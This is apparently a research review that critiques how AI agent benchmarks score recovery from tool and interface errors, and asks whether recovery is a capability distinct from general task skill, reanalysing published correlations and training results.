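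DeepSeek scores higher on ToolMaze's separate recovery rate, 37.7% to 28.4%, but that rate doesn't always exclude the skill needed to finish the task. On the 100 tasks with several alternative multi-step routes, DeepSeek succeeded in 38 runs with an explicit permanent fault, and its recovery rate was 38.38%, or 38 of the 99 runs that encountered the fault. The recovery and success counts also match for GLM-5.1 (28 of 99) and Claude (23 of 100). Either the agents finished the task every time they found another route, or the scoring credited a new route only when the agent completed it. The two measures differ for explicit transient faults, where DeepSeek recovered in 84.7% of the runs that encountered the fault and completed 68.0% of all tasks.

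Zhu and colleagues also measured wasted effort after a fault:

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest steps needed / steps taken) × success

Success is scored as 1 or 0. An agent that takes five steps where four would do has a cost of 0.2, and one that fails the task has a cost of 1, so general skill affects this score. The published averages also assign a cost of 0 to every run that never encountered the fault, which lowers the average for agents that often fail before reaching it. With explicit transient faults, Qwen3.5-35B failed 59.5% of its runs but had an average cost of 32.7%. Since each failure after a fault has a cost of 1, at least 26.8% of its runs failed without encountering the fault. Claude failed fewer runs (51.0%) but had a higher average cost (49.0%). Averaging only over runs that encountered the fault would remove this distortion.

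### A prompt that warns of failures

Zhu and colleagues repeated the faulted runs with a prompt warning agents about unreliable tools. They told agents to check whether results made sense, and to stop and report the problem if a necessary step was impossible. They also mentioned that other combinations of tools might work.

With this prompt, Claude's recovery rate rose from 59.7% to 90.6% for explicit transient faults and from 5.1% to 30.0% for implicit transient ones. Claude could evidently retry a failed call but often didn't without the warning, so an evaluator who used only the standard prompt would have mistaken this habit for a lack of ability.

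Some of the warning prompt's benefit came from telling agents how ToolMaze scores them. When a tool fails permanently and has no substitute, the benchmark counts stopping as success, but only the warning prompt includes an instruction to stop. On tasks with a single route, the prompt raised DeepSeek's success rate with explicit permanent faults from 5% to 39%. On tasks where DeepSeek could switch to an equivalent tool, the rate rose only from 68% to 75%. A fairer test of the warning would include the instruction to stop in both prompts.

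### Does recovery improve more slowly than general skill?

Zhu and colleagues found that across the six open-weight models, clean success rises by 17.85 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the recovery rate rises by only 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery is a distinct capability that ordinary scaling does little to improve.

Two tests of the same skill can improve at different rates if one is much harder, so different slopes don't establish that recovery is a separate skill. The recovery rate averages four faults, and without the warning the six models recovered from implicit faults only about 9% of the time. At that level, an improvement may add few percentage points. Explicit transient faults have the opposite problem, since even a weak agent can do well on them by repeating the failed call.

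Log-odds give a rough estimate of this effect. Around the six models' average clean success rate of 55%, a rise of 17.85 points is about 0.73 log-odds. If recovery from each type of fault improved by the same 0.73, the recovery rate would rise by about 15 points for each type of explicit fault and 6 points for each type of implicit fault, or about 10 points on average. So more than half of the 13-point gap between the two slopes could arise because the recovery rates are closer to 0% or 100%. Recovery improved about half as fast as this calculation predicts, which is some evidence of a real difference, but it comes from only six models.

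The number of parameters is also a poor measure of capability. The three Qwen models have 27, 35 and 397 billion parameters, yet all three have clean success rates of about 42% and average recovery rates of about 29%. The slopes therefore depend heavily on differences between model families, which also differ in training.

A more direct check is to compare recovery with clean success. Across the six models, the average recovery rates in the table correlate with clean success at 0.39, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.9. Leaving out MiniMax-M2.7 raises the correlation to 0.63. Recovery could therefore be almost unrelated to general skill or follow it closely.

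### Expected Recovery Regret

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose comparing an agent with the best possible response to the same faults. They define Expected Recovery Regret (ERR) as:

ERR = expected loss of the agent − expected loss of the optimal policy

A policy here is a way of choosing actions. Each step adds 1 to the loss if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the tokens it uses. Each step has 0.9 times the weight of the step before.

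Nobody knows the optimal policy for a realistic task, so the paper links ERR to an efficiency score that is easier to measure:

efficiency score = R / (1 + 0.5C)

predicted ERR = 10 × (1 − efficiency score)

R is the share of faulted runs that complete the task, and C is the average number of tokens used, scaled to between 0 and 1. The factor of 10 comes from the weighting of later steps, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

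The paper calls R a recovery rate, but it is the success rate with faults, so the score includes all of an agent's general skill. Suppose agents A and B both have a cost of 0.2. Their predicted ERRs are 3.5 and 6.8 with the fault, and the same formula gives 1.8 and 5.5 for their clean runs. The gaps, calculated before rounding, are 3.4 with the fault and 3.6 without it, so B would have higher regret even if there were no fault.

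Subtracting the optimal policy's loss doesn't solve this problem. If both agents face the same faults and have the same reference policy, its loss cancels out of the comparison:

ERR of A − ERR of B = loss of A − loss of B

To remove the effect of general skill, an evaluator would have to subtract each agent's own loss in clean runs. ERR is more useful for comparing recovery procedures on the same model, as Vuddanti and Chittiprolu mostly do, as long as the procedures don't also change how well the model performs in clean runs.

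They tested the predicted relationship with five procedures. The weakest completed 38.2% of its runs, with a predicted ERR of 6.88 and an observed ERR of 7.17. The strongest completed 94.7%, with a predicted ERR of 1.86 and an observed ERR of 1.87. The efficiency score adds little to the success rate in this comparison, because the adjustment for cost divides each procedure's success rate by between 1.16 and 1.22, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

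The close match between prediction and observation is also hard to interpret. Since the true optimum is unknown, Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure observed regret against the best procedure they tested for each benchmark and model. That procedure should have a regret of zero by definition, but the lowest reported value is 1.87. They acknowledge that this choice of reference may explain part of the match, and that they tested only models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Even a perfect match would show only that success and cost predict total loss under faults, and an agent's total loss depends on its general skill as well as its recovery.

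## Testing whether recovery is a distinct capability

Adjusting a recovery score for general skill is worthwhile only if agents still differ consistently after the adjustment. Several benchmarks report that they do. Lim and colleagues conclude that recovering from an error is "a capability distinct from clean-start success", and *UndoBench* describes task competence and recovery as "distinct dimensions". The evidence for these claims is weaker than the wording suggests.

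### Three answers

Recovery may be a separate capability. An agent in a broken state has to doubt its record of what it has done, find the mistake and undo it, and a smooth run requires little of this. Agents may also get little practice at recovery during training. Hu and colleagues reviewed seven earlier collections of training data for computer-use agents. Four contained only trajectories without errors, and just one included explicit corrections, each made immediately after a single injected error. An agent could therefore become very good at tasks without learning how to recover from errors.

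Another answer is that recovery is mostly general skill applied in a harder state. The agent still has to read the screen, work out what the task needs and choose a good next action, however it reached that state. Clean runs also involve a lot of recovery. In Du and colleagues' robot tests, about half of the successful episodes included a failed action. An agent that couldn't recover would rarely have a high clean success rate on long tasks, so clean success and recovery rates should rise together.

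"Recovery" may also be several skills, such as noticing an error, tracing its cause, planning a repair and knowing when to stop. An agent might be good at repeating a failed call but bad at spotting a false value, and a single recovery score would not describe it well.

### What would tell them apart

Lower scores after a fault are consistent with all three answers. *UndoBench* bases its claim on the drop in success between clean and faulted runs, but any harder test produces lower scores. Suppose three agents complete 90%, 70% and 50% of tasks in clean runs, and 50%, 30% and 10% with a fault. Each loses 40 points, so we could predict the faulted rates exactly from the clean ones, and the fault test would tell us nothing new about how the agents differ. *UndoBench*'s main experiment also used only two models, which is too few to show whether recovery follows general skill.

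A change in ranking is better evidence if it is larger than chance variation and caused by the error. The ranking changed in Recovery-Bench, but the comparison included only five models and had no pre-error control.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a criterion that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959 for deciding whether a test measures something distinct. Roughly, scores on tests of the same ability should correlate more with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. The three answers lead to different predictions for recovery.

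| Evidence | Separate capability | General skill | Several skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between recovery and general skill, corrected for noise | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | Depends on the kind of error |
| Agreement between recovery tests after removing general skill | High | None | High only for similar errors |
| Effect of training on recovery | Better recovery from many kinds of error, with little change in clean runs | Improvement in both | Better recovery only from the kinds of error in the training data |

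### Clean success against success after an error

AndroidFlux has the best data for testing the correlation, because 34 agents attempted the same 80 human-checked tasks from a clean start and after an error. Lim and colleagues write that recovery "only partially correlates" with clean success, without giving a coefficient. The counts in their tables give a correlation of 0.80. (This figure and the other AndroidFlux correlations below are new calculations from the published results, not figures from the paper.)

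The paper gives inconsistent figures for FinalRun, a harness that supplies knowledge about phone apps. It lists 33 recoveries in 80 cases but a recovery rate of 43.75%, which is 35 of 80. The correct count is probably 35, because FinalRun's separate results for replayed and snapshot cases add up to that. Using 33 would lower the correlation to 0.79.

If the agents were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from 0.63 to 0.89. The real uncertainty is greater because ten of the 34 agents are general-purpose Qwen models and eight are versions of GUI-Owl. One agent, MobileRun, also scores far above the rest in both conditions, and without it the correlation is 0.76.

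Chance variation in the scores makes a correlation look weaker than it is. Psychologists correct for this with the reliability of each score, meaning the share of the differences between agents that isn't due to chance:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of clean score × reliability of post-error score)

The corrected correlation depends on how we estimate the reliabilities. A simple method treats an agent's 80 results as 80 tosses of the same weighted coin. This gives reliabilities of 0.92 for the clean scores and 0.81 for the post-error scores, and a corrected correlation of 0.92. On this estimate, recovery looks like little more than general skill.

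But the coin-toss method exaggerates the noise. An agent that completes half of a fixed set of tasks usually completes mostly the same ones each time, so its total varies less than the number of heads in 80 coin tosses. Lim and colleagues ran six agents four times in each condition, so we can measure the variation directly. The variance between repeated runs averaged about 1.8 for clean scores (after scaling from 116 tasks to 80) and 5.2 for post-error scores. The variance between agents was 211 for clean scores and 89 for post-error scores. These figures imply reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.94, and a corrected correlation of only 0.82.

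The lower figure, 0.82, is more credible for these tasks because the coin-toss correction gives an impossible correlation of 1.27 when applied to scores just before and just after the error. A correlation of 0.82 means that clean success accounts for about two thirds of the real variation in success after an error. Lim and colleagues' "partially" is therefore fair, although the relationship is strong.

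Some of the exceptions are too large to be chance. From a clean start, GUI-Owl-32B completed 43 of the 80 tasks and Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 41, ranking 11th and 12th of the 34 agents. After an error, GUI-Owl-32B completed 21 and fell to a tie for 25th, while Gemini Flash 3.8 completed 43 and rose to second. That is a gap of 22 cases, and no agent's total varied by more than seven across the four repeated post-error runs.

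### The same comparison just before the error

Part of the gap between clean and post-error success can come from having to resume partway through a task, which a pre-error control separates from the effect of the error. Twenty of the agents also have published scores from the checkpoint one step before the error. The table shows how closely the three scores follow one another across those agents, in the larger set of 312 cases and in the 65 human-checked cases with a pre-error control. (In the smaller set, the clean scores cover all 80 tasks.)

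| Scores compared | 312 cases | 65 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start and just after the error | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Clean start and just before the error | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Just before and just after the error | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An agent's clean score predicts its pre-error score barely better than it predicts its post-error score, so most of what weakens the link between clean and post-error scores is present before the error occurs. In the larger set, the clean score adds almost nothing to a prediction of the post-error score once the pre-error score is known (the partial correlation is 0.12).

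The two outliers fit this pattern. In the larger set, GUI-Owl-32B completed 60.6% of tasks from a clean start, 41.3% when resumed just before the error and 28.2% when resumed just after it. Of its total loss of 32 points, 19 came from resuming and 13 from the error. Gemini Flash 3.8 did about as well from all three starting points, so neither resuming nor the error visibly lowered its score. Errors do seem to lower GUI-Owl-32B's score more, but an evaluator with only the clean and post-error scores would considerably overstate the difference.

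If pre-error runs vary as much as post-error ones, correcting for that variation raises the correlation between the two scores in the 65 cases to about 0.95. Success before the error would then account for about nine tenths of the real variation in success after it, which makes success after an error a poor measure of any separate recovery skill. Such a skill may still exist. Both scores depend heavily on finishing the task, and differences in finishing skill could hide smaller differences in recovery. Agents that repeat the error in the control run also make the two scores more alike.

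### Whether the cost of an error carries over

If agents differ in a lasting recovery skill, those with a small drop from pre-error to post-error score in one set of cases should also have a small drop in another.

In the 65 cases, GUI-Owl-7B completed 11 fewer tasks after the error than before it, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed two more. The variance of this difference across the 20 agents was 12.3, compared with about 4.9 from run-to-run variation alone. The error therefore seems to hurt some agents more than others on these particular cases, although the estimate of run-to-run variation comes from only six agents.

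The drop in score after an error is less consistent between the two sets of cases than the raw post-error score. Across the same 20 agents, the drop in the 65 cases correlates with the drop in the 312 cases at only 0.33 (95% interval −0.13 to 0.67), while the raw post-error scores correlate at 0.93. An unadjusted recovery score can therefore be highly repeatable mainly because skill at the tasks is repeatable.

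The lower correlation, 0.33, depends heavily on Gemini Flash 3.5 Computer Use, which lost no points to the error in the smaller set and 17.6 in the larger one. Leaving this agent out raises the correlation to 0.60, but the only reason to exclude it is that its two results disagree. Wrong labels in the larger set and the agents that resumed from their own histories may also have weakened the agreement. These results are compatible with either a modest, lasting recovery skill or none.

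This is also an easy test of agreement, since both sets consist of phone tasks and share most of them. A convincing test would use different benchmarks, but few agents appear in more than one. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,216 desktop cases with natural errors, and three of its models also appear in AndroidFlux. The table shows success immediately after the error.

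| Model | Desktop cases | Phone cases (AndroidFlux, 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 28.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 30.0% |

GUI-Owl-7B ranks last on desktops and first on phones, though it leads on phones by only one case. It also completed the most phone tasks from a clean start, so its higher rank there may have nothing to do with recovery. An evaluator needs a control in each benchmark to compare recovery across them.

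Tests with the same label may measure different things. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between agent safety benchmarks. How evaluators score the same answers can also affect whether a test appears to measure general capability. On R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise risky behaviour in records of agents' actions, one score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while another correlated at 0.16.

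### Noticing, retrying and repairing

If recovery consists of several skills, some changes should improve recovery from one kind of error but not from others. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found a possible example. They varied how error messages were presented to 13 open models, for instance where the message appeared in the conversation and what guidance came with it. The best form raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The same form made no measurable difference on the 24 tasks from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, which include silent corruption as well as visible failures.

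We would expect this if noticing silent errors and responding to announced ones are separate skills, because an agent can't benefit from a better error message when there is no message. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the second benchmark measures agreement with a final state that even clean runs often fail to reproduce, and so could easily miss a real improvement.

ToolMaze's own results also support this. Across its seven models, recovery from temporary failures with an error message correlates at 0.28 with recovery from permanent failures with an error message, and at 0.12 with recovery from temporary false values. Recovery from temporary false values correlates at 0.77 with recovery from permanent ones. Seven models are far too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that retrying a failed call has little to do with spotting bad data.

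Duan and colleagues examined whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later errors in the same task. In 613 pairs of errors, agents that had recovered from the earlier error were more likely to recover from the later one when both were of the same type. Evidence of a benefit was limited when the types differed. Agents may have reused what they learned from the first repair. The result could also arise because some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that fixes one easy error will probably fix the next.

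An agent's success at completing tasks after an error can also change without a similar change in how often it notices errors, although this doesn't always support the idea of several recovery skills. On Bu and colleagues' desktop cases, GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors and completed 23.4% of tasks when it took over immediately after the error. When it worked with Jedi-7B, a model that finds where to click, it recognised 34.6% of errors and completed 55.8% of tasks. It was barely better at noticing errors, but the agent was much better at operating the computer, so ordinary skill at the task can evidently more than double a recovery rate.

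In Li's mathematics experiment, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29.1% of them. Li concludes that detection and correction are largely independent. But a model may reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying its mistake, so some of these corrections may depend on ordinary mathematical skill.

### Harnesses and reasoning modes

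Comparing different agents doesn't show why their scores move together. Changing one thing about an agent is a more direct test. The table shows how several changes affected the number of tasks completed in AndroidFlux's 80 human-checked cases. The last five rows compare a model with a version that reasons explicitly before acting.

| Change | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.0 inside MobileRun | +31 | +32 |
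| Gemini Flash 3.0 inside FinalRun | +21 | +13 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B with reasoning | −11 | −11 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning | −15 | −10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with reasoning | −20 | −10 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with reasoning | −12 | −8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B with reasoning | +5 | +4 |

Every change moved both scores in the same direction. MobileRun raised success from 40.0% to 78.8% in runs with a clean start and from 27.5% to 67.5% in runs that began after an error. These gains are about equal, as were its gains before and after an error in the larger set. MobileRun may still help partly by improving recovery, since agents also make errors in clean runs.

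The model's reasoning setting may explain part of the increase. Without a harness, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 22 tasks after an error with reasoning on and 33 with it off. If MobileRun used the model with reasoning off, its 54 completed tasks should be compared with the 33.

In the larger set, FinalRun raised clean success from 46.2% to 68.3% but left post-error success almost unchanged, at 39.1% compared with 39.7%. Success just before the error also rose little, from 41.3% to 43.3%, so the gain again depended on whether the agent started the task or resumed it, rather than on whether an error had occurred. FinalRun's knowledge of apps apparently helps an agent that plans a task from the beginning much more than one that takes over partway.

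### Training on recovery

Training that improved recovery and left everything else unchanged would be some of the best evidence that recovery is a distinct capability. Lim and colleagues tried this by training copies of Qwen3-VL-4B on 2,400 examples each, drawn in different proportions from ordinary phone use, states just after an error and states just before one. A reward model scored the actions each copy proposed. They then tested every copy on the 65 replayed cases. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

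| Training examples | Clean start | After an error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13 | 14 |
| Ordinary use only | 15 | 11 |
| 75% ordinary, 25% after an error | 15 | 16 |
| 50% ordinary, 25% after an error, 25% before | 19 | 14 |
| 50% ordinary, 35% after an error, 15% before | 17 | 17 |
| 40% ordinary, 35% after an error, 25% before | 18 | 17 |
| After an error only | 12 | 20 |

Training only on states after an error raised post-error success from 21.5% to 30.8%, a gain of six cases, and lowered clean success from 20.0% to 18.5%, a loss of one. The gain is weak evidence by itself because each copy was trained only once, and in an earlier experiment, two runs that were identical except for their random seed differed by four cases in post-error success.

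The full table is more persuasive. Post-error successes rise with the share of error states in the training data, from 11 at 0% to 14 and 16 at 25%, 17 at 35%, and 20 at 100%. Clean success doesn't follow this pattern, so error states probably teach something that ordinary examples don't.

It is less clear whether they teach recovery in general. Lim and colleagues didn't test the trained copies from the point just before the error, so the gain could come from practice at resuming tasks. The training data also cover 90 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, so they include at least 39 of the 65 test tasks, though with different details. A stricter test would use new tasks and unfamiliar kinds of error.

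In robotics, Wang and colleagues report a larger effect in *Replan for Error Recovery*. Removing the recovery examples from the training data lowered the model's recovery rate from 65.47% to 39.12%, while its progress score on the tasks stayed about the same. The benchmark scores corrections separately from finishing the task, so skill at finishing tasks is unlikely to explain the 26-point drop. This is the clearest case of training affecting recovery more than general performance, but it doesn't show whether the skill extends to errors unlike those in the training data.

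Some training improves both recovery and general capability. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 recoveries from real failures. On recovery cases outside the training data, the share of errors it recognised rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, and its average score for the parts of the task it completed rose from 5.0% to 16.1%. The model also completed more tasks from a clean start. The share it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on one benchmark and from 24.1% to 34.9% on another.

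This fits the view that recovery and general skill are closely connected, but the training data make it hard to tell. Each example continues until the task is complete, so the model practised ordinary work as well as repairs. The researchers also built the training workflows from tasks in the benchmark where the model improved more.

Training data with more recoveries doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared models trained on the shortest successful attempts at a set of tasks with models trained on the longest successful attempts at the same tasks. The longest attempts contained more errors and recoveries, but the models trained on them did worse. The study measured overall performance, so these models may have become better at recovering while losing efficiency elsewhere.

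### General factors in AI benchmarks

Models' scores on ordinary benchmarks vary mostly along a single dimension, which makes it plausible that error recovery reflects general capability rather than a separate skill. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor, an underlying quantity inferred from scores that rise and fall together, explained 75% of the variance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

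Models may also differ in narrower abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, only borderline significant dimension on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds one dominant factor, but reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge. The number of factors depends partly on the sample and the method. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that fitted several factors to 29 models, and another that identified a general factor and one mixed factor.

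These studies don't show whether recovery is distinct from general capability, because their benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and ordinary task completion. *PACE* (2026) lists error recovery among 11 capabilities that agent benchmarks require, but the list is a way of organising benchmarks and isn't evidence that recovery is a separate capability. Rabanser and colleagues measured both accuracy and success under faults in 15 models, but most of the models scored too close to the maximum to reveal much about how they differ.

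Zhu's study shows how researchers could test recovery properly, although none of its benchmarks tests recovery. It covers 96 model configurations, each scored on 12 benchmarks, four of which represent paid professional or agentic work. Zhu used two methods to test whether these four measure something distinct, and the methods gave different answers.

The structural method checks whether a group of benchmarks forms its own factor. Since newer models tend to be better at everything, Zhu first removed the part of each score that release date predicts. The work benchmarks still didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had chosen in advance.

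The predictive method is to hide one benchmark and predict its scores from the others. An average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in the work benchmarks, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was unlikely to be due to chance, but with some prediction methods the average did better. The average therefore missed some useful information, even though the work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own.

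A recovery score, too, might improve predictions slightly without measuring an independent capability. To find out, researchers would need results from several recovery tests for dozens of models that also have results on many ordinary benchmarks. A single recovery test wouldn't be enough, because it can't show whether different tests of recovery agree. Such a study can sometimes provide evidence of a distinct ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which measures creativity in 83 models, checked whether its creativity factor was only general capability and reports that the factor remained.

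There is already evidence that recovery within a single run helps predict success, even after accounting for the model and the task. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 2,230 trajectories in which an agent had left a workable path. With the model, the task and earlier progress held constant, agents that returned to the path within three decisions succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 6.0 to 14.4). This difference is much smaller than the 39-point gap in Duan and colleagues' unadjusted data, and part of it may still be due to some errors being easier to recover from. Even among the 1,301 trajectories that recovered from every deviation, only 408 succeeded. The paper doesn't use these results to rank agents by general recovery ability, because the agents didn't start from the same errors.
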